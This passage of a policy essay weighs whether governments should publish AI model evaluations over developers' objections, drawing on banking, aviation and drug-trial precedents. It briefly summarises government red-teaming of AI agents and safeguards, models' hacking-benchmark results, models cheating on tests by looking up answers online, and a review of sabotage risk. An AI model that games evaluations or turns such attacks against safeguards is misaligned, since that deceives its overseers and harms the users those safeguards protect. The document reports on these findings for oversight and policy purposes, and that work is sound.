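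A duty to publish would be better at preventing governments from withholding evaluations than from softening them. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could still publish on time after choosing easier tasks, spending fewer days on the model or describing a serious weakness in mild language. To catch this, outsiders would need the methods and scores, and preferably the test plan written before the results were known. Taylor, who wanted evaluators to work alongside the companies' engineers, likewise relied on published methods and repeatable measurements to keep them independent.

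### Who would override a developer

Many people want governments to publish more about AI testing, but few of them have said that a developer's objection should not count.

The two best-known requests in Congress were about restarting CAISI's publications. Senator Budd (2026) asked in a letter for publication "to the extent possible". He did not propose a law or a deadline, or mention objections from developers. His wording would allow for a developer's veto as well as security restrictions. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary in August why officials had blocked the centre's reports. Most of his letter was about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He pointed out that the administration, in its own AI plan, had told CAISI to publish evaluations on that subject "as appropriate". Neither man asked for a report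 on any American model.

Civil-society groups have asked for more on testing than on publication. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called on the Senate to require "substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations" of advanced models. Under such a law, developers could no longer refuse to be tested. The groups did not say who would publish the results or in how much detail, so a developer might still be able to block a report. Rocco reported in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* that a separate coalition of 28 groups wrote to the White House that month, asking it to release its voluntary testing framework. That would show the public the rules of the tests but not the results.

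The Cato Institute came closer to supporting a general duty to publish. It argued that an evaluation regime fails in its basic purpose if nobody outside can see the results, and it accepted only "specific, targeted restrictions" on information that could help attackers. That reasoning leaves little room for a developer's veto, since a company that could suppress the government's evaluation would decide whether the public saw either that evaluation or the company's own. But the institute did not discuss consent directly, and Taylor did not say whether a developer could keep its model out of the public tier.

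The clearest request to publish without a developer's permission came from British MPs. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called on the government to identify the models that AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had changed their models as a result and whether any had refused to. It also asked the government to name any company that had denied AISI access. The MPs did not make these requests conditional on developers' consent, but they asked only for a single reply to Parliament and did not propose a permanent legal duty or the release of full methods and scores.

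The government answered in January 2025, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). According to *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, the government said that many details of AISI's work with developers were commercially sensitive and that it could not publish them. A year later its position had hardly changed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Narayan (2026) answered a question in Parliament about early access to new models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister declined to give a "running commentary" and said that AISI aimed to publish results where possible. According to the question, AISI had received Gemini 3 before its release. By late October 2026, no evaluation on AISI's blog named Gemini 3 in its title or summary.

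## The case for requiring the developer's agreement

Safety is a better argument for requiring the developer's consent to publication than commercial sensitivity, the main reason British ministers have given for their silence about AISI's tests. A developer that lends a state evaluator an unreleased model can also share a version without safeguards, its notes on known weaknesses and its engineers' time, though no British or American federal law requires it to. It will share more if it controls what becomes public. The evaluator then finds more faults, and the developer can fix them before anyone exploits them. Publishing against the developer's wishes would put this cooperation at risk, and the published findings may be out of date by the time the model is released. A mistaken evaluation could also drive away a company's customers and investors before anyone corrected it, because people trust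 a government's verdict.

This argument applies only to models that developers lend to evaluators, since an evaluator can test a model on general sale without the developer's help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 15 of its evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Three of them, all on Chinese models, had no company involvement.

### Deeper access and quicker repairs

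The best evidence for the argument comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

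UK AISI spent the summer of 2025 trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change its product, its enforcement and the training of its filters. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

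According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company also gave government testers its list of documented vulnerabilities and the scores that its misuse filters assigned. It wrote that deeper access had led to more sophisticated discoveries. After one of them, it redesigned the safeguard instead of patching the individual vulnerability.

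Both companies chose which examples to report. Still, their accounts show that a private warning can lead to a quick repair, and that testers used material no outsider could have obtained. The accounts are weaker evidence that confidentiality made the companies willing to share more. Neither company explained who controlled publication under its agreement, or said it would have shared less without that control. Both also described the flaws publicly after dealing with them, which suggests they needed a delay more than permanent confidentiality.

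Developers also worry about leaks. Hurel and colleagues, whose research Google supported, found that companies restrict private evaluators' access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without information they need. But an evaluator can guard a company's secrets and still decide for itself what to publish. METR (2026) described sorting its information into six levels of confidentiality, with rules for unreleased models much like AISI's.

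### Findings that could mislead

An evaluator that publishes too early can overstate or understate a model's risks. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't use the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but later worked out how to exploit them. A report published before then would have understated the risk.

AISI warned in 2024 against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. It was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be similar to the final model but available earlier. It had not decided how similar they had to be, so findings from a proxy, like those from a development checkpoint, might not apply to the released model.

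Testers also work under conditions that attackers don't have. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, the company had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI pointed out that this helped the institute find failures that a malicious user would have struggled to find. OpenAI (2026) made a related point in August about cyber evaluations run with lowered safeguards. A headline that government testers had broken a product could be true and still mislead customers. The developer knows exactly what it gave the testers, so it is well placed to notice a misleading claim in a draft.

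### What companies ask of outside testers

The terms of government access agreements are mostly secret, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with private assessors. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), an assessor must get the company's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends on the results.

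The contract also treats whatever an assessor learns from an unreleased model, including individual versions and snapshots, as OpenAI's confidential information. Results from an early snapshot that never went on sale could therefore stay confidential after the finished product came out. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and the assessor may make disclosures that the law requires. If government agreements contain a similar exception for disclosures, a law requiring publication would override the company's right of approval without breaking the contract.

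OpenAI seems to have used this power sparingly in the public cases. Its communications and legal team had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. Sato, who answered questions about the report on METR's behalf, said the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions or tone, and Sato thought the review reasonable for a report that was not meant as formal oversight.

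OpenAI asked for a more awkward change to a later METR post about gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. METR (2025) had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and compared the company's published paper with an earlier draft to show how it had followed this up. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence of how the company had responded to criticism. We also can't tell from these cases how often OpenAI refuses approval, because there would be no public record of a blocked report.

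In early 2026 METR tried an arrangement in which companies had no right to approve its public report. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, explicitly as notice and not as a request for approval, and made minor edits in response. METR said it had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects. This is evidence against the claim that companies will give evaluators access only if they can approve the report.

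The companies still had a lot of control. They could redact private information about themselves, and they could leave the project unannounced until they had approved the use of that information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also wrote that its need for good relationships had affected its judgement calls, a pressure testers can feel even when the company has no veto. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

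### Bank examinations and stress tests

Banking is the best precedent for keeping official findings about a company private. American examiners inspect large banks continuously and give each a CAMELS rating, from 1 to 5, for its overall condition. The rating is confidential by law. Regulators want bankers to speak frankly to examiners, and they worry that publishing a bad rating could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money, and destroy a bank that might have survived.

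But this confidentiality doesn't depend on the bank's consent. A bank can't refuse an examination, and federal rules generally forbid it to publish its own rating, even a good one. Regulators must also publish their final enforcement orders against banks, with narrow exceptions, so the public learns about many of the most serious problems when regulators act on them. AISI and CAISI don't issue such orders, so if a developer blocked one of their reports, the public might never learn about the problems it described.

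In 2009 the Federal Reserve ran stress tests on 19 companies that held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. The tests estimated how much money each company would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. On 24 April the Fed departed from its usual secrecy and published its method. Regulators gave the banks their results privately the same day and asked them to keep the results secret, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Hennessey (2009), a former economic adviser to President George W. Bush. Hennessey saw a small chance of a panic, but a much larger chance that markets would be better informed.

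The Fed published the results for each bank on 7 May. Ten banks had too little capital. They and several others then raised $100 billion in shares, and only one had to use the government's offer of capital. In 2010 Congress required annual stress tests and the publication of their results. By 2013 the Fed was publishing each bank's projected capital ratios and its expected losses on mortgages, credit cards and other types of loan.

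Economists had reasons to expect harm from this. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, described four dangers:

- Banks might stop insuring one another against losses once everyone knew which of them were weak.
- Managers might choose loans that did well in the test over loans that were better in the long run.
- Investors might overreact to a public result, partly because each expected the others to react.
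- Traders might do less research of their own, so regulators would learn less from market prices.

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models how disclosure can stop banks from insuring each other. Suppose a bank suffers an extra loss if its assets are worth less than 1, and two banks have assets worth 1.2 and 0.9. If nobody knows which bank is weaker, they can agree to pool their assets and split them equally, leaving each with 1.05. If the regulator identifies the weaker bank, the stronger one has no reason to share, and the weaker one suffers the extra loss.

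Silence works less well when banks are weak on average. Suppose three banks have assets worth 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. Their average is 0.9, so sharing among all three can't bring each up to 1. But the regulator could announce that the first two average exactly 1, without saying which is stronger. Those two can then share, and only the third remains in danger. In this model, the regulator should reveal only part of what it knows.

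Goldstein and Sapra still thought publishing stress tests was beneficial overall. They recommended combining banks' results where possible, publishing individual results only when they were as precise as possible, and announcing the remedy together with the bad news. They gave little weight to the business a bank might lose through disclosure, because its competitors would gain it, and wrote that a regulator concerned with the public good "is unlikely to be swayed by proprietary cost arguments".

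Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner looked for these harms in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2015), which a finance journal published in 2017. They studied nine dates from 2009 to 2015 on which the Fed released results. They measured the size of each share-price movement and ignored its direction, because good news for one bank can cancel out bad news for another in an average. In the three days around a release, the tested banks' shares moved by 2.75% on average after allowing for general market movements, compared with the usual figure of about 1.5%. The movements were larger for banks with more debt.

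An official finding about a company can therefore move its share price, as supporters of consent say. But the price movements suggest that investors learned something useful, and the study found little sign of harm. Compared with other large banks, the banks in the original test gained more than four stock analysts each, and the analysts' forecasts became no less accurate. Tested banks did not consistently shift their lending towards loans that the Fed rated as safer, and they did not borrow less from other banks.

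The evidence has limits. Two of the three economists worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the system that ran the tests. They noted that most of the releases came in calm years when few banks failed, and that they could not see changes within each category of loan. Goncharenko, Hledik and Pinto had a less reassuring result. In their model, disclosure lowered the expected risk-adjusted profits of a substantial minority of banks, especially the most important ones. They found support for this in the stress tests of 2011 and 2014.

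The Fed itself became more cautious about disclosure in the next crisis. In June 2020 it planned to limit the results it published for each bank from its tests of the effects of Covid-19. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, argued that this would weaken the tests' credibility and threaten financial stability.

The worst dangers of publishing bank evaluations don't apply well to AI. Depositors may lose money in a run if others withdraw first, but customers who read a bad report on an AI model can take time to decide. AI developers also don't rely on one another for emergency cash. Two of the other dangers do apply, since developers could train for the test and readers could overreact to a score. But governments can reduce both risks without the developer's agreement by keeping test questions private and stating uncertainty clearly.

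### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The argument from candour has its strongest support in aviation. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report dangerous situations, including their own mistakes. The FAA had started a similar programme a year earlier, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could punish them, so NASA took over as a neutral party.

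NASA removes the details that identify the person reporting. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can also avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, subject to some other conditions. A 1996 law applies a similar idea to companies by letting the FAA withhold volunteered safety information if disclosing it would discourage others from volunteering the same kind.

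A pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake, and might not report it without protection. A state evaluator's findings come from its own tests, so once it has the model, it doesn't need the developer to admit anything. In that respect, an evaluation is more like an inspection than a pilot's report.

If a company gives testers its notes on known weaknesses, as Anthropic did, the testers will probably find more faults than they would at a company that shared nothing. Publishing the two reports side by side could then make the more open company look worse. A law could reduce this unfairness by protecting the notes and requiring every report to state how much access the testers had. Some unfairness would remain, because many readers would look only at the number of faults.

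NASA also puts many of the reports in a public database after removing the names, so other pilots learn about the hazard without learning who made the mistake. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, where there are few leading developers and a detailed description could identify the company. It would also be less useful, since a customer choosing between models needs to know which one has the fault.

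### Commenting and blocking

A developer with a right to comment could read a draft, point out errors, ask the evaluator to remove particular secrets and publish a reply, but only a right to block would let it stop the report. Countries involved in an air accident investigation can comment on the report but cannot block it, and American banks saw their 2009 stress test results 13 days before the public did.

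Most of the arguments for consent support only a right to comment. If a draft contains a mistake or describes an outdated version, the developer can say so and the evaluator can correct it. If they still disagree, readers can see both views. A veto would prevent some false reports, but it would also let the company block true ones that may damage it just as much. If the developer needs time to fix a flaw, that justifies a delay with a fixed limit. One day was enough to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, though a redesign like Anthropic's would take longer.

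Material that the developer volunteers needs stronger protection, but an outside reviewer can check what the developer redacts. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic had shown METR the unredacted text, and METR's public review covered both Anthropic's argument and its redactions. Readers who could not see the redacted passages still had an outside opinion on whether Anthropic was right to remove them.

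A right to comment can also turn into a negotiation. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2009 that the Fed had reduced its estimates of how much capital several banks needed after they objected to the preliminary results. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the banks had corrected errors or pressured the Fed into lowering its estimates. A publication duty could guard against this by setting a short deadline for comments, leaving the final wording to the evaluator, and requiring the evaluator to publish the developer's objections and any resulting changes.

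Only the argument from access justifies giving developers a veto rather than a right to comment. If developers would provide access to their models only in return for the power to block reports, an evaluator that offered them just a right to comment would have nothing to publish. The four companies in METR's pilot provided access without that power, although each had a period in which it could have withdrawn unnoticed.

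## The case for secrecy on security grounds

People who put security first want the state, not the developer, to decide which findings stay classified. The state's intelligence agencies may know which criminals or foreign agencies are looking for help, and which defences they still have to get past. A developer knows its own secrets and reputation, but doesn't necessarily know about these threats.

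American officials have acted on this view without explaining it at length. In August 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, referred to "specific security concerns", according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), and added that industry was sensitive to them too. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping its testing framework private. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the framework was still changing. The fuller argument has four separate claims:

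- A report can direct attackers to a useful model or a weak safeguard.
- Published tests stop working, because models learn the answers or developers train for them.
- Results show criminals and foreign governments what the state can detect.
- Results show rival countries how far a nation's models have come.

All four concern what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called information hazards, risks that come from spreading true information. How far they justify secrecy depends on how much the government would disclose.

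### Directing attackers to a model

An announcement that a test took place gives an attacker almost no useful information. A headline result might give more. Bostrom pointed out that drawing attention to a fact can be harmful even when the fact is already public. A criminal choosing among a dozen models, for example, could save time by reading which one the government considers best at hacking. Scores would also show how often the model succeeds, and the full record of a successful run could serve as instructions.

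Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of what a government's headline result adds, because Anthropic and AISI both published results on its hacking ability. In its system card, the safety report that a developer issues with a new model, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in real software and often turn them into working attacks. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public hacking test, in each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also summarised the work of unnamed outside testers, who found that the model could attack small company networks with weak security from start to finish but failed on a simulated industrial system.

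UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reached nearly the same conclusion about small, weakly defended networks. It also reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks and completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI gave the limit on how much text the model could process in each attempt, and ended with advice to organisations about updates, access controls and logging.

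An attacker who had read Anthropic's card would have learned little from AISI's headline. The scores would have helped them estimate how often an attack might fail and what it might cost, but only if they could get access to a model that Anthropic was still restricting. Neither document explained how to carry out the simulated attack.

AISI's report provided a second opinion, which the card could not. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later explained, some observers had doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because several benchmark results came from an early, weaker version. That assessment changed after testers, including AISI, measured the version that partners received. Those results could persuade sceptical attackers, as well as sceptical security managers, that the model was much better.

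Government reports reveal more when the developer has not published its own results. Z.ai had published nothing on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, as CAISI noted in its full assessment, so CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 was new information. Z.ai also could not recall copies people had already downloaded. On the security argument, a government should be especially reluctant to publish a finding like this. Yet every model that NIST lists as assessed since the June halt is Chinese and has downloadable weights. Four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks.

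A reasonable defence of those reports is that the warning helps defenders more than attackers, because a hospital's computer staff are less likely than attackers to have time to try the model themselves. Z.ai seems to have made a similar judgement about its next model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it.

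Naming a closed model sold to the public could also help an attacker who has no access to a restricted one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that in May AISI named GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos as having "substantially exceeded" its estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing. But testers often switch off safeguards that remain in the public version of a closed model. The information also went out of date quickly, as by July four publicly released closed models had completed AISI's 32-step attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

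The security argument is stronger for biology, because a company can fix a software flaw in days, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that fast. Details of which stages of weapons work a model helps with could therefore remain dangerous for years. General findings are less sensitive, and developers have already published some. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work. If a government confirmed this in one sentence, those actors would learn very little, and everyone else would learn that the company was not exaggerating.

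### Tests that stop working

A test stops measuring a model's skill once the model has access to the answers, a problem called contamination. This can happen during training, if the developer's data include the test, or during the test itself, if the model can look up the answers online.

In 2025, CAISI searched its own records for the second kind. On Cybench, whose 40 challenges come from past hacking competitions, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet, one in which OpenAI's o3 had, and none for the other models it checked. Successful cheating seemed fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. CAISI warned that its search could have missed some cases.

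Developers can also train for a test without seeing the answers, by giving a model practice on similar tasks. A headline score helps them little with this and a description of the method helps more, but only the tasks themselves let a model memorise solutions. Contamination is therefore a strong argument against publishing full data but a weak one against publishing scores. AISI has described its 32-step attack in a research paper and still used it to compare models in July.

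The usual remedy is to hold back some test items, so that evaluators can publish the rest as examples. If a model does far better on the public items than on equally hard private ones, it has probably had access to the answers.

Keeping test items private protects the answers, but it also means fewer people can notice when the scoring is wrong. CAISI used a partly private version of one hacking test, and loopholes in the automatic scoring still gave several models credit for tasks they had not done as intended. The outside researchers who built the test had published an account of such loopholes, along with corrections that CAISI planned to adopt.

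Developers may also be able to see private test questions, because a closed model normally runs on its developer's servers. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. They may have held back the rest to keep them private, but they did not give details.

Tests become less informative as models improve, even if nobody leaks them. After Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench, Anthropic considered the test too easy to be informative, and AISI expects that networks without defenders will soon be too easy to separate the best models. Once a government has retired a test, it could publish the tasks without losing much, unless they would help someone carry out a real attack.

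### What rivals learn about the state

If a foreign intelligence service had hidden something harmful in a model, it would want to know whether British or American testers could find it. From a detailed report that gave the model a clean result, the service would learn that they had missed it. This is a good reason to classify some methods, though outsiders can't judge how often it applies because the evidence would itself be secret. But it has little bearing on headline scores, because publishing a result on a simulated attack shows that the government can run one, which was already known.

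The June executive order's threshold for covering a model is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). If it were public, a developer could avoid attention by adjusting a model to score just below it.

But a voluntary scheme also depends on developers knowing whether it applies to them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that they might not know in advance, and that the criteria would not go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard. Semafor reported that some in the industry feared companies left out of the White House's briefings would not volunteer at all. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wants to go further and require disclosure of any system that reaches a level defined by the classified process, whatever its stage of development, but developers could hardly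 comply without knowing that level.

The worry about rival countries is strongest for models not yet on sale. A columnist at Semafor argued that early access could give the American government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Much of that advantage disappears once the model goes on sale. ExploitBench, one of the tests in the Kimi K3 report, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, so a Chinese laboratory can run it on American products. Results for American models with their safeguards switched off would be harder to reproduce, and the report gave those only as averages.

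American officials have publicized the country's relative position in AI when it was favorable. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a NIST press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". If a government publishes results that show a wide lead and later stops publishing, rivals may infer that the lead has shrunk.

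### Publishing later or to fewer people

Security researchers deal with a similar problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. Under a policy that Google's Project Zero team adopted in 2021, makers normally get 90 days. If they fix the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the update. Without a deadline, a maker could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it.

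Anthropic followed the same order with the web browser Firefox. It worked with Firefox's maker, Mozilla, to find and fix flaws in version 147. After version 148 fixed them, Anthropic turned the old flaws into a test and published how well its models could exploit them. The American government's June order, published in the Federal Register, also created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Nick Andersen, the acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, told the August conference that it would allow disclosure "at scale".

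Delaying publication works well when an evaluation finds a weak safeguard on a closed model, because the developer can repair it. It works less well when the evaluation finds a dangerous ability. If a model is good at hacking, the remedy is for thousands of organisations to improve their own security, and they will never all finish. Cairncross told another conference, according to CyberScoop, that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". He was talking about keeping advanced AI from adversaries, but the same reasoning could justify holding back a report for some months. A law would have to set the release date, because the reasoning doesn't provide one.

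Pooling results from several models, as in AISI's trends report and the averages for American models in the Kimi K3 assessment, hides how each model performed. Readers learn how large the danger is without getting a ranked list of models to misuse. But pooling has the same drawbacks as removing companies' names from reports, since informed attackers can often guess which model is involved and ordinary customers can't.

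A government can also give the full report to selected readers who have passed security checks or signed confidentiality agreements. Anthropic did something similar with a sensitive claim in the Mythos Preview card. It wrote that human researchers, not AI, had produced the recent jump in its models' abilities, and that it could not prove this publicly without revealing research secrets. It gave outside reviewers more detail. Other readers still couldn't check the claim themselves, but they could rely on the reviewers as well as the company.

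Restricting evaluations to selected readers gives whoever selects them power over everyone else. The White House planned to show its testing framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which left other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess at its contents. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* objected that a few large companies would know the standards while their competitors did not. Small businesses and local hospitals are also unlikely to get clearance, although AISI's findings suggest that weakly defended networks like theirs are most at risk.

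### Secrecy that protects officials

Classification can also hide a merely embarrassing finding or a decision that favours a friend. Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, that secret testing lets people suspect that a company won approval through cronyism or that the testers ignored a serious flaw. People can be just as suspicious when the government acts against a company, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

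Critics can point to reasons for suspicion. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), some AI developers made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for regulatory exemptions. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about military uses of its models. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to hostility towards Anthropic. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, the decision raised questions about whether the feud with Anthropic had played a part. The administration's allies denied that it had.

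This evidence shows that officials had motives and opportunities, but not that anyone classified a particular finding to help or hurt a company. The closest known case is NIST's red-teaming report, which officials shelved, reportedly for political reasons, without classifying it. However, if officials had successfully concealed a finding, there would be little evidence of it.

One White House official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That asserts the government's discretion but doesn't answer the suspicion of favouritism. A better defence is that officials can also show favouritism through what they publish. Lutnick used the DeepSeek evaluation to promote American products, and a minister who can choose what to release could publish only the faults of companies he dislikes. Under the June order,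 several agencies with different interests also take part in the classified process, so burying a finding would probably require more than one of them to cooperate. According to the Brennan Center, however, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, which weakens this second argument.

The two sides disagree more about whether to publish the programme's rules than about whether to publish its test material. Neil Chilson, a critic at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The four security claims do little to justify hiding the whole programme. A threshold might need protection, but an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which agencies run the tests, what confidentiality terms they offer or how they choose the companies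 that get early access. Even so, the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework after a non-profit sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A publication duty could exempt classified findings and still make classification harder to abuse. The law could require the evaluator to announce each classified evaluation once the model is on sale, state which kind of harm justified the secrecy, and set a date for reviewing the classification. The public could then see, without learning the results, whether officials classified evaluations of some companies' models much more often than others'.

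## What selective publication did to medicine and social science

Supporters of a publication duty say that selected findings mislead readers even when each one is accurate. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in drug studies and social experiments, because in a few cases they could find the unpublished studies and compare them with the published ones. This distortion, called publication bias, arises when a study's result affects its chance of publication.

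### How accurate studies add up to a wrong answer

Suppose 30% of patients recover on a placebo and 32% recover on a new drug, so the drug's true effect is two percentage points. A hundred research teams each give the drug to about 1,070 patients and a placebo to the same number. Few teams will measure exactly two points, because by chance some groups contain more patients who would have recovered anyway. With groups this size, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result away from the true effect, is about two points. Roughly two-thirds of the teams will therefore measure between zero and four points, and the average of all hundred results will be close to two.

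Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a result that large, in either direction, only one time in 20. Here the drug has to appear to help by at least 3.9 points, and about 17 of the hundred teams will get such a result. If journals print only those 17, readers will see an average effect of about five points, two and a half times the true one. Combining the 17 studies only gives a more precise estimate of this inflated effect, because chance favoured the drug in all of them and the results that would have balanced them were never published.

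If journals also publish one in ten of the other 83 studies, the published average falls to about 3.8 points. Larger studies help more. With 16 times as many patients in each group, the standard error falls to half a point and about 98 of the hundred teams get a significant result. The published average is then almost exactly two points, even though journals still reject every result that isn't significant.

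The psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979 and described the worst case of selective publication. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) explains that journals might contain only the 5% of studies that falsely show an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers.

### Unpublished studies, switched outcomes and favourable wording

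Leaving a study unpublished is only one way to filter results. Researchers can also publish it but change what it appears to show.

Suppose a trial measures patients' mood, sleep, anxiety and ability to work after four weeks and again after eight, giving eight results. If the drug does nothing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them significantly favours the drug is 18%, compared with 2.5% for a single result chosen in advance. In practice the chance would be below 18%, because patients whose mood improves often sleep better too. But researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the data can still turn many failed trials into apparent successes. This is called outcome switching, and researchers can do something similar by changing the method of analysis.

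Favourable wording, often called spin, doesn't change the numbers. Authors might open with a minor success and mention the disappointing main result several pages later. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* describes switching and spin as separate responses to the same pressure from editors and reviewers who expect clear results.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

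A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins. This makes it hard for a company to hide a trial from the FDA or switch the trial's main outcome, although it can leave the trial unpublished or switch the outcome in a journal article.

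In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to the journal articles they could find on the same trials. The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, all but one of the positive trials had appeared in journals.

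A later recount put the number of other trials at 37. Journals reported only four of these in a way that agreed with the FDA. They published 11 in a form that conflicted with the FDA's judgement and never published the remaining 22. A doctor who read every article would have thought that more than nine in ten trials had succeeded.

The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The standardised effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores, was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The drugs still beat placebo on the complete evidence, but by less than doctors had reason to believe.

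The exaggeration also varied from drug to drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that replacing published data with FDA data reduced the estimated effect by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone. A doctor who used the journals to choose between two drugs could therefore have picked the weaker one.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals reported seven of the other 15 accurately, compared with four of 37 such trials for the older drugs. The published effect size was 0.29 and the FDA's was 0.24, a gap about half as large as for the older drugs.

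Six of the 15 unfavourable trials were never published. Five of those six tested vilazodone, and another review described the five as "astonishingly unfavorable". Vilazodone's published effect size was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data.

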